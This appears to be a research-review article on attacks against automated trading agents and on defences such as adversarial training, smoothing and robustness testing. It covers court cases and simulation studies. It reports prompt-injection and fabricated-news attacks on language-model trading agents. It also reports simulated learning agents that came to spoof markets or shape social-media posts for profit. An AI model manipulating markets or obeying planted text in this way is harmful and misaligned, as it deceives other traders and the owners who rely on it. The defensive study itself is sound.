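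Speed matters much less if the victim is slow or follows a simple rule. The Norwegian traders worked from home computers through internet brokers, and a full cycle took them a few minutes. They hurried mainly because other people's trades could move the robot's bid before they finished. In the example above, if someone else made three small sales just before the final step, the robot's bid would drop from 104 to 101, and the traders would lose 100 kroner instead of gaining 3,020.

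### Practising on a live victim

One of the two traders, Svend Egil Larsen, said the robot was fairly obvious. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it ..." he told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age. A few trades were enough because the robot reacted the same way each time. A neural network that takes 45 numbers as input may react differently to the same order depending on the rest of the book, recent prices and its own holdings, so an attacker would need many more examples of its reactions.

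These examples cost money. With a one-cent spread, buying and reselling 100 shares costs $1 before fees. Ataiefard and Hemmati's adversary trained on up to 4.7 million steps. Making one such round trip every hundred steps in a real market would cost about $47,000 over that many steps, plus any losses from price moves. A trading firm could afford that, but the exchange and the victim's owner could see its trades while it trained.

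The victim may also change before the attacker finishes training. The Timber Hill robot kept the same flaw for months. One of the dissenting judges pointed out that a human trader would normally notice such a losing habit and stop, whereas the program continued until the people responsible for it found the problem. A frozen neural network would do the same. The time available to an attacker therefore depends heavily on how closely the owner watches the agent's results.

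### Thin markets and other traders

The court considered the lack of other buyers and sellers central to the Norwegian traders' success. In the earlier example of the square-root rule, moving the price by 0.1% took $5 million of purchases in a stock that trades $500 million a day. In an equally volatile stock that trades $1 million a day, the same move takes only $10,000. But an attacker can also win less money from a victim in the smaller market, and a repeated pattern is easy to notice.

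*Robotsaken* (Falkenberg Kjøde, 2010), a presentation for Norway's financial regulator, reported that the same three exchange members took part in every suspicious episode and accounted for 80% to 90% of the volume in most of them. The traders' activity set off the exchange's automatic alarms several times, and on March 14, 2008, the head of surveillance halted trading in one of the shares.

Anonymity protects a victim from other traders much better than it protects an attacker from the authorities. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that order records let a supervisor reconstruct what a firm ordered, when and through whom. An attacker that spread its orders over several brokers would be harder for competitors to recognise, but investigators could still combine the brokers' records.

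Competitors in a real market can also react to an attack, whereas the background traders in ABIDES follow fixed rules and never learn to recognise one and profit from it. Expert witnesses told the Norwegian court that a rational trader who saw the pattern repeated would understand it and adapt, although the leading judge thought this required a trained eye. An attack that lasts all day, like the one in the 2023 simulation, would give professional traders plenty of time to notice it.

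### A trap for trading bots on Ethereum

In a much larger case in April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million in 12 seconds from bots on Ethereum, a public blockchain (Toon, 2026, *Code is Law*). The bots were making "sandwich" trades. When they detected that someone was about to buy a token, they bought it first, let that person's purchase raise the price, and then sold. Their reaction was easy to predict because a large pending purchase of a thinly traded token would lead them to buy ahead of it.

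According to the indictment, the brothers submitted such purchases as bait. They also ran validators, computers that take turns adding the next block of transactions to the blockchain. An intermediary program called a relay was supposed to hide the contents of a block until the validator had committed to it. The brothers exploited a flaw in the relay to see the contents early, kept the bots' purchases and replaced the bait with their own sales. The bots ended up with tokens they could not resell for close to what they had paid.

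Only the bait resembles an attack made by trading in the market. Most of the brothers' advantage came from seeing everyone's pending orders and then rearranging them, which an ordinary exchange member cannot do.

The jury at the brothers' first trial, in 2025, could not agree on a verdict. On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them of wire fraud and money laundering because the government had not proved that they made a material misrepresentation. Prosecutors had focused on false entries that the brothers sent to the relay, but Chowdhary (2026) explains in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* that these entries did not affect the relay's behavior.

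Clarke did not decide whether the scheme was moral or broke other laws. She also stressed that Ethereum has no terms of use and lacks the safeguards of regulated markets. The ruling therefore offers little reassurance to an attacker on a stock exchange.

### When trading becomes manipulation

Ataiefard and Hemmati write that an adversary "can legally act as trader" while manipulating the market against a competitor. They are right that an exchange member may place orders, but that doesn't make every way of trading lawful. Manipulation can be illegal even when it consists entirely of real orders and trades.

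All five judges in the Norwegian case agreed on that point. The law, which followed an EU directive of 2003, covered trades and orders that were likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secured an abnormal or artificial price. The judges found that the traders' conduct fitted both descriptions, even though the trades were genuine and the traders risked their own money.

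Three of the five judges still voted to acquit, reasoning that the law's wording covered more than the law was meant to prohibit. The leading judge, who had some doubt about this view, gave weight to the traders' openness, their small size, the slight harm to the wider market and evidence that other professionals accepted such conduct. She also reasoned that a firm may knowingly choose an imperfect program because a better one would cost more than the occasional loss.

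The two dissenters replied that the traders had created artificial prices dozens of times, solely to profit from them. They were also not persuaded that only Timber Hill had been harmed. The head of a bank's derivatives department had contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's products.

An attacker who copied the 2023 experiment would have a weaker defence, because it would be hard to present the attack as a small trader openly correcting an inefficiency. The simulated adversary started with as much money as its victim, lost much of it while trading, and was rewarded in training for disturbing the victim's decisions.

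An artificial price also does not have to last for any minimum time to count as manipulation. The Norwegian judgment cites a 2011 ruling to this effect by the EU's Court of Justice. In that case, a trader pushed a share price down to €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares during that second. The price soon settled at €80.15, giving the trader a gain of almost 10%.

The EU has since replaced the directive with the Market Abuse Regulation, whose Article 12 names algorithmic and high-frequency trading. *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, a penalty decision by the Norwegian regulator Finanstilsynet, quotes the article. Under it, placing, changing or cancelling orders counts as manipulation if it has a misleading or price-distorting effect and, for example, makes it harder for others to identify genuine orders. A planted bid meant to change what a trading agent reads could easily meet that test.

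American law puts more weight on intent. The Commodity Exchange Act, as amended by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, bans spoofing on futures markets and defines it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the first criminal conviction under this ban.

Michael Coscia's software placed a small order that he wanted filled and large orders on the other side of the book, then cancelled the large orders within a fraction of a second. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of the small orders filled, compared with less than 0.1% of the large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to work as decoys. The court distinguished the large orders from those a trader cancels when conditions change, because Coscia never meant the large orders to be filled.

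An attack that uses real trades instead of cancelled orders would fall outside this definition of spoofing. For shares, however, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids moving the price through a series of trades to induce others to buy or sell. An adversary that trades to make its victim trade comes close to that description.

### Intent when a learned policy places the orders

A neural network has no intent in the legal sense, so a court would look at the intent of the people who built and used it. Coscia's instructions to his programmer were strong evidence against him, and a learned adversary's reward formula could be similar evidence. Ataiefard and Hemmati's formula explicitly rewards the adversary for changing the victim's output, so its owner could hardly claim that the effect was accidental.

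The harder case is a program that learns to spoof when its owner asks only for profit, as Byrd's did in simulation. The owner may never have written down, or even thought of, a plan to cancel orders. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, warn that learning agents can come to manipulate markets this way, and that current model-risk rules assume a fixed algorithm that a firm validates once.

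European market rules can cover such behaviour more easily because they depend mainly on the effect of the orders. The Norwegian court said lawmakers chose this approach because they expected purpose to be hard to prove. EU law still requires intent for the most serious criminal penalties, though. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the EU's securities regulator also holds a firm fully responsible for algorithms it gets from others.

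Under the American ban, a prosecutor would have to connect the intent to cancel to a person, and test results could provide that connection. If a developer's own tests show that almost none of an agent's large orders fill, and that the agent profits by trading the other way while they are on display, the developer can't easily deny knowing what the agent does. The position of an owner who never ran such tests is less certain. Not testing may not be a safe defence, because another American rule, the futures regulator's Rule 180.1, covers reckless as well as intentional manipulative schemes.

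### Learned agents in live markets

These attacks matter only if learned agents trade in real markets. Some banks have used reinforcement learning with real money, mainly to carry out large client orders at good prices. JPMorgan began trials of a program called LOXM in 2017, and the Royal Bank of Canada introduced one called Aiden in 2020. The client or fund manager decides what to buy, and the program divides the order and times each part.

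A program that must complete a buy order gives an attacker less to exploit than an agent that is free to buy or sell. A planted bid will not make it switch from buying to selling, but might make it buy too early or at too high a price. Its commitment to completing the order could also make it more predictable.

Public information does not show how much trading is done by learned policies, what inputs they use, or how often their owners retrain them. Firms have commercial reasons to keep this secret. Ataiefard and Hemmati tested their industrial partner's agent only in the simulator and did not report any trading with real money.

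A live agent also operates under controls that an outsider cannot see. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* points out that EU rules require investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them, check orders before sending them, and monitor trading in real time. If the firm caps the agent's position at 1,000 shares, for instance, an attack that makes the policy order 10,000 will result in a purchase of at most 1,000. An attacker who practised only on a copy of the policy would not know about the cap.

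### Trading agents built on language models

Agents built on large language models have reached ordinary investors more visibly than reinforcement-learning agents have. According to Wang and Saxena, Robinhood began letting customers connect such agents to their brokerage accounts in 2026, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. Researchers have attacked these agents mostly with text.

Wang and Saxena tested about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. Fabricated news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, while text that tried to override its instructions succeeded 14% of the time. Two fake reports of about 30 words each worked on all 15 stocks. When they removed cues such as a named source or the word "BREAKING", the same false claim's success rate fell from 100% to zero.

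Na and colleagues used a stricter measure of success, counting an attack only if it produced the particular decision the attacker wanted. When manipulated items made up 10% of what one component of the system read, 19% to 30% of the decisions that could change in the attacker's favour did so. These lower rates are not directly comparable, because they also used a different system, in which several models check one another's work.

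An attacker can also combine trading with social media posts. In Byrd's 2025 simulation, a reinforcement learning agent traded shares and controlled a language model that wrote posts. A second program traded based on the mood of the posts it read. The learning agent increased its profit by choosing how positive or negative its own posts sounded, although it was rewarded only for the value of its portfolio.

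None of the attacks on trading agents that Wang and Saxena or Na and colleagues review relies on orders alone. The closest to an orders-only attack is Wang and Saxena's fake panel of market indicators, which changed the agent's decision 91% of the time when it was about to hold, but only 12% of the time when it was about to buy. The panel was text, and an attacker would have to move the actual price to produce the same readings from real market data.

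That would be expensive in the large American stocks these studies use, and far cheaper in a small stock or an obscure cryptocurrency. A social media post, by comparison, costs almost nothing. But an attacker who practised in a cheaper market would face a less stable target than the Timber Hill robot, because language-model agents don't reliably make the same decision twice on identical inputs, and the companies that supply the models can update them at any time.

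## Training and testing agents against hostile traders

Most attempts to protect trading agents rely on adversarial training, in which the agent trains against an opponent that seeks its worst case. The developer looks for the policy π that solves

max over π [ min over ν of V(π, ν) ],

where ν is the opponent's policy and V is the agent's expected total reward when the two meet. Suppose one policy earns $100 on a normal day but loses $50 on the worst day an opponent can arrange, while another earns $80 and $40. Adversarial training favours the second. The result depends on what the opponent can do, and in trading research it has usually controlled the market's settings instead of trading.

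### An opponent that sets market conditions

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, brought the method to market making. Their market maker quotes a bid and an ask for one unit each, around a price that starts at 100 and moves randomly for 200 steps. The opponent controls three settings:

- the drift b, or the average change in price over an episode, from −5 to 5;
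- the arrival rate A of market orders on each side, from 105 to 175 per episode;
- the decay k, from 1.125 to 1.875, which sets how quickly fills become rarer as the market maker quotes further from the price.

A quote at distance δ from the price fills at a rate of A·e^(−kδ). At the standard settings (b = 0, A = 140, k = 1.5), quoting 0.71 away on each side produces about 48 fills per side and a total profit of about 69. If the opponent sets A and k to their worst values, the total profit from the same quotes falls to about 39.

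One step of training runs as follows:

1. Both players observe the time and the market maker's holding, say 10 units.
2. The opponent chooses the settings, say a drift of −5.
3. The market maker chooses its bid and ask.
4. The simulator moves the price and decides at random which quotes fill. This drift lowers the price by 0.025 per step on average, so the holding loses 0.25.
5. The market maker's reward is the change in its cash plus holdings. The opponent receives the same amount with the sign reversed.

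Both players updated their policies every 100 steps, and training lasted a million episodes. The opponent learned to push the price down when the market maker owned units and up when the market maker had sold units it did not own. Holding 10 units throughout an episode of this drift would cost 50, so the market maker learned to keep its holding close to zero.

Spooner and Savani then tested the market makers at the standard settings, without an opponent:

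| Training | Mean profit | Standard deviation of profit | Standard deviation of final holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 67.0 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| Random settings | 66.7 | 11.8 | 7.1 |
| Opponent controls arrivals only | 66.9 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Opponent controls decay only | 66.9 | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Opponent controls drift only | 65.5 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| Opponent controls all three | 65.1 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
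| Standard settings, small penalty on holdings | 66.1 | 7.4 | 3.0 |

Training against the full opponent reduced average profit by 3% and the variability of profit by 44%. A small penalty in the reward gave most of that benefit without an opponent (last row). The opponent mainly taught the market maker not to hold inventory, which a designer can teach directly. An opponent that controlled only arrivals or decay did not help, probably because a market maker can do little about a lack of customers.

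Spooner and Savani describe the opponent as a proxy for other traders who would like to profit at the market maker's expense. But the opponent changes the drift for free, while a hostile trader would have to buy or sell, pay for the resulting price impact and eventually close its position. The strongest drift moves the price by 5% in an episode with an ordinary volatility of 2%. If the episode is a day, the square-root rule given earlier implies that an attacker would have to trade 25 times the day's normal volume to produce that move.

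The opponent also can't use a hostile trader's main method of attack, which is to distort the order book the agent sees, because this market maker observes only the time and its own holding. Training therefore can't have taught the market maker to handle a bid placed to mislead it.

### Later versions of the opponent

Researchers have since changed what the opponent controls and how the agent can respond. According to *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024), the opponent in a 2021 successor by Gašperov and Kostanjčar moves the market maker's own quotes. An outsider could do that only by breaking into the market maker's software.

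Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, let the market maker decline to quote, which might help against a hostile trader as well as in a bad market. They trained the opponent first, stored its trained policy in the simulator, and trained the market maker against it. A second network then learned to choose between quoting on both sides, on one side or not at all. The option made almost no difference. Without a penalty on holdings, a market maker that always quoted earned 57.7 (standard deviation 3.49), while one with the full choice earned 57.6 (standard deviation 3.46) and still quoted on both sides 99.6% of the time. The researchers suggest that any single trade carried little risk because the market maker traded one unit at a time.

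Adversarial training reduced profit more here than in the 2020 study. A market maker trained at the standard settings earned 66.8, with a standard deviation of 11.3. One trained on random settings earned 61.0, with a standard deviation of 4.1. Training on random settings achieved 92% of adversarial training's reduction in risk and lost 64% as much profit.

*Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* makes the market more realistic. Each trade makes further trades more likely for a while, so orders arrive in clusters, and each trade also moves the price. The new opponent controls the strength of both effects along with the three original settings, and the market maker has a memory network (an LSTM) to help it recognise a developing cluster. The researchers compared average profits in the worst 10% of runs, in 19 test markets that included these:

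| Test market | Random settings | 2020-style opponent | New opponent and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Few orders, rising price | −1.8 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| Many orders, falling price | 24.0 | 18.4 | 27.3 |
| Clustered orders | 15.2 | 15.1 | 24.5 |
| Few, clustered orders, rising price, strong price impact | −1.4 | 4.5 | 10.7 |

Training against the 2020-style opponent beat training on random settings in only nine of the 19 markets. The new method beat the 2020-style opponent in all 19 and random settings in 18, but it changed the opponent and also gave the market maker a memory network. The researchers did not test a market maker with that network trained on random settings, so the gain may come from the memory rather than the opponent. The random settings also included clustering and price impact, which the 2020-style opponent did not control.

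These agents may also have needed more training. They trained for 800,000 steps, while Spooner and Savani's 2020 agents trained for a million episodes of up to 200 steps each. At the standard settings, the new method earned 27.0 on average, while Spooner and Savani's agents earned 65 to 67 in what appears to be the same market. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how quickly each method learns.

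*Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* provides the best evidence that a learned opponent improves on random variation. A neural network generates artificial price histories from 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates, and the opponent distorts the indicators to make the agent lose. The agent decides once a day whether to bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out.

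The researchers tested it on nine exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) from 2021 to 2024. It returned an average of 16.5% a year, compared with 12.0% for a version trained with random distortions, and did better on every fund. For one fund, the printed results of the random version are identical to those of an unrelated method, which looks like a copying error, but the comparison still holds for the other eight. The test used recorded prices, so it measures robustness to a changing economy, not to a trader who reacts to the agent's trades.

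### An opponent that has to trade

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, tested both kinds of opponent on one market maker, agent A. The first opponent does not trade. It sets volatility and the arrival rate of orders, and it learned to do so by harming a market maker that follows a fixed rule. The second is a rival market maker whose reward is the negative of A's. It has to post quotes, accept the resulting trades and bear the risk of what it holds. The researchers also trained a rival that simply maximises its own profit:

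| Agent A's situation | A's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, standard settings | 506 | – |
| Alone, opponent sets volatility and arrivals | 626 | – |
| With a profit-seeking rival | 193 | 275 |
| With a hostile rival | 81 | 261 |

Agent A earned 24% more under the opponent meant to create bad conditions. A also had fewer steps without a trade, so more orders had probably arrived. The hostile rival cut A's profit by 84%, but the profit-seeking rival caused about three-quarters as large a loss, so most of the harm is what any good competitor would cause. Compared with the profit-seeking rival, the hostile one earned 14 less and reduced A's profit by a further 111, giving up about 12 cents for each extra dollar A lost.

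The hostile rival won by quoting closer to the price, which brought it 84% of the trades. A can't see other traders' quotes, so the rival did not mislead it. The price follows a random path that no trade affects, so the rival could not move it either. The result is therefore evidence about hostile competition, not about deceptive orders.

Training under the opponent that sets market conditions did not protect Agent A from the hostile rival. The researchers also tested the rival against a market maker that had trained alongside A but never under the market-setting opponent. That market maker kept 24% of the profit it made alone, compared with 16% for A. One pairing is weak evidence, but it suggests that training against another trader may be more useful here than training against changing conditions.

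### Does protection extend to the next attacker?

An agent that has learned to beat one adversary may still lose to a new one, as Gleave and colleagues' runner did after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in more depth using KataGo, a Go program that an earlier adversary had beaten by getting it to misjudge a ring of stones.

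KataGo's developer had added positions from that attack to its training, and the improved program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the improved program, using 8% as much computing power as the defence. Its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. Another new adversary won 91% of games with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

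The researchers next ran nine rounds in which an adversary found an attack and KataGo learned to resist it. The final version of KataGo usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. A new adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of KataGo's computing power, still won 81% of games. Letting KataGo examine eight times as many positions before each move reduced that adversary's win rate to 4%, but the last adversary in the series won 42% of games even when KataGo examined 128 times as many. A third defence, a different network design, lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it.

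Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. Finding the attacks to train on took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. An agent that has stopped losing to its training opponent may therefore still have weaknesses that the opponent never found.

Defences may work better in markets than in Go. The Go attackers could query the victim's network as often as they liked, and losing a game used only computing time. A trader without a copy of the victim has to pay for every experiment, so a defence that only makes new attacks harder to find could make those attacks unprofitable.

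A new attacker may also have a different goal. A trader who wants an agent to buy at half past ten, so that the trader can sell to it, does not need to minimise the agent's profit for the day. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, studied attackers who want a particular behaviour. In its experiments, the attacker altered what simulated robot arms observed to make them do the opposite of their task.

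In one test, an arm trained to open a window scored 4,505 points for closing it while under attack, almost as many as an arm trained to close it. Two kinds of adversarial training lowered this only to 4,270 and 4,041, because they had prepared the arm for attackers who wanted it to fail at its own task. Smoothing brought it below 500. This method penalises a policy for changing its actions when its input changes slightly. Yamabe and colleagues' version minimises

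−J(π) + λ · max over ν of Σ γ^t · D(π(·|s_t), π(·|ŝ_t)),

where J is the usual expected reward, ŝ_t is the altered observation at step t, and D measures the distance between the two sets of action probabilities. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ^t makes early steps count more. The developer doesn't need to guess what the attacker wants, because an attacker can't steer a policy that barely reacts to the altered input.

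Smoothing that weights all steps equally limited the arms' ordinary performance. Concentrating the penalty on early steps raised that performance by 28% on average. In one of the ten tests, however, this time-weighted version gave no protection, while the equal-weight version stopped the attack almost completely.

Smoothing is reasonable to try on a trading agent, but it is still a proposal, and these experiments did not involve trading. The defence assumes that the attacker can change each input only slightly, but a planted bid can more than double the size at a price level. A smoothed agent would also react less to genuine orders, which could cost it money every day.

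### Other ways to limit the damage

#### Features that are costly to fake

A designer can give more weight to information that an attacker has to pay to change. Completed trades are one example, because a round trip normally costs the attacker the spread, while an unfilled bid costs nothing. Another option is to ignore orders until they have waited for, say, five seconds, which forces the attacker to risk a fill. The agent would then react late to honest orders too. In fast markets, where orders inside the spread have often disappeared within a fraction of a second, it might ignore nearly all of the most recent information. None of the studies of robust trading agents above tests this proposal.

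#### Random timing and size

An agent that always reacts in the same way is easier to exploit. Nicolai and Risteska use a simple model to show how randomness might help. Suppose an attacker buys 100 shares and the victim then buys 300, which earns the attacker $1 when it sells. If the victim instead buys either 100 or 500 with equal probability, the attacker still earns $1 on average, because its profit depends on the victim's average order. Random timing works better than random order size. If the victim waits half the time and the attacker has to sell on schedule, the attacker either earns $1 or loses $2, for an average loss of 50 cents. However, the victim sometimes misses the price it wanted by waiting.

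Randomness may also make an agent harder to copy. In *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*, Piazza and Behzadan (2021) had agents occasionally take a worse action at random, within a limit on the performance they could lose. They report that this hindered imitation in Atari games.

However, noise can also make attacks more harmful. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), researchers added noise to the recorded behaviour that an attacker learned from. In one simulated drone task, the attack then did less harm in 14 of 15 cases, but in another, smaller attacks did between 2.4 and 25 times as much harm as they had without the noise. Random execution is still untested as a defence for learned trading agents.

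#### Exposure limits

Capping the number of shares an agent can hold limits its losses even if an attack succeeds. With a cap of 1,000 shares, a ten-cent price move costs the agent at most $100. But the cap also prevents larger trades that would have been profitable, and it doesn't stop small losses from adding up. The Timber Hill robot lost its money in dozens of small episodes, so a limit on daily losses would have been more useful. However, an attacker who wants a competitor out of the market could trigger that limit deliberately.

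Spooner and Savani's market makers all had the same position cap of 50 units, so their results don't show how much the cap helped. A cap limits the loss from a given price move, but its effect on a determined attacker hasn't been measured.

#### Stopping on unfamiliar input

A separate program could estimate how unusual the current order book is and stop the agent when that estimate exceeds a threshold, but false alarms are a serious problem. An agent that reads the book every 20 milliseconds makes 1.17 million readings in a trading day, so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would stop it about 117 times.

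Markets also change without an attacker. In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, the test data differed visibly from the training data. The paper's agent includes a network that predicts the range of likely returns. The researchers suggest that persistent errors in these predictions could indicate a changed market or an adversary, but they did not test them as an alarm for attacks. An attacker could also avoid such an alarm by placing orders that look ordinary, or set it off on purpose.

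Some agents can't freely stop quoting because exchange rules require market makers to stay active. Wang and colleagues note that the London Stock Exchange requires registered market makers in certain funds to quote for at least 90% of continuous trading in the mandatory period. Deutsche Börse requires its regulated market makers to quote for 50% of daily trading hours, averaged over a month, but exempts them in exceptional conditions.

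#### Hiding part of the book

An exchange could remove the false signal by hiding some price levels. In the spoofing simulations described earlier, this helped simple learners only when the asset's value was fairly stable. Its effect on deep policies is unknown. All traders would lose the hidden information, including those not under attack.

Byrd's penalty for spoof-like behaviour restrains the firm's own agent but does not make it any less exposed to other traders' orders.

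### A robustness test

A developer could run a useful test in ABIDES or a similar simulator, where every participant has to place orders and pay for its trades:

1. Freeze the final agent, together with the position and loss limits it will have in live use.
2. Train several new adversaries against it from scratch. Reward some for their own profit and others for the victim's loss, and record how much training each one needed. Give some of them only public market data, and others the victim's actions or a copy of its policy.
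3. Run the same simulated days with no extra trader, with a random trader, and with each adversary. The random trader should have the same budget as the adversary and trade about the same amount.
4. Report the victim's loss and the attacker's profit or loss in dollars, after fees and after both have closed their positions.
5. Repeat the runs with an undefended version of the agent, and train new adversaries against that version too.
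6. Repeat everything in thin, normal and busy markets.

A test needs both the random trader and the learned adversaries, because testing with random interference alone can make a defence look much better than it is. The 2023 trading experiment lacked the random trader. In one robot task in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, adversarial training reduced a measure of unsafe behaviour under random disturbances from 48 to between 0.1 and 15. Under a learned attack, the measure was 65 to 72.

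Suppose the test produces these average daily results:

| Extra trader | Undefended agent | Defended agent | Extra trader's result against the defended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $900 | – |
| Random | $800 | $750 | −$300 |
| Most harmful new adversary | $200 | $600 | −$500 |

The adversary costs the defended agent $300 a day. A random trader costs it $150, so the other $150 is the extra harm from training the adversary. The adversary pays $500 to cause the $300 loss, which makes sense only if it gains something elsewhere. The defence costs $100 on a normal day and saves $400 on a day with an attack, so it saves money overall if attacks occur on more than one day in five.

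Pairing the days also reduces the number of simulations needed. If the difference between paired days has a standard deviation of $50, 100 pairs are enough to detect a $10 effect at two standard errors, far fewer than the earlier unpaired example required.

In the 2026 test markets, training against the 2020-style opponent produced a better market maker than training with random settings when orders were few and the price was rising, but a worse one when orders were plentiful and the price was falling. An average could hide this reversal, so the results for each market should stay separate. A firm that trades both large and small stocks might need a different defence for each.
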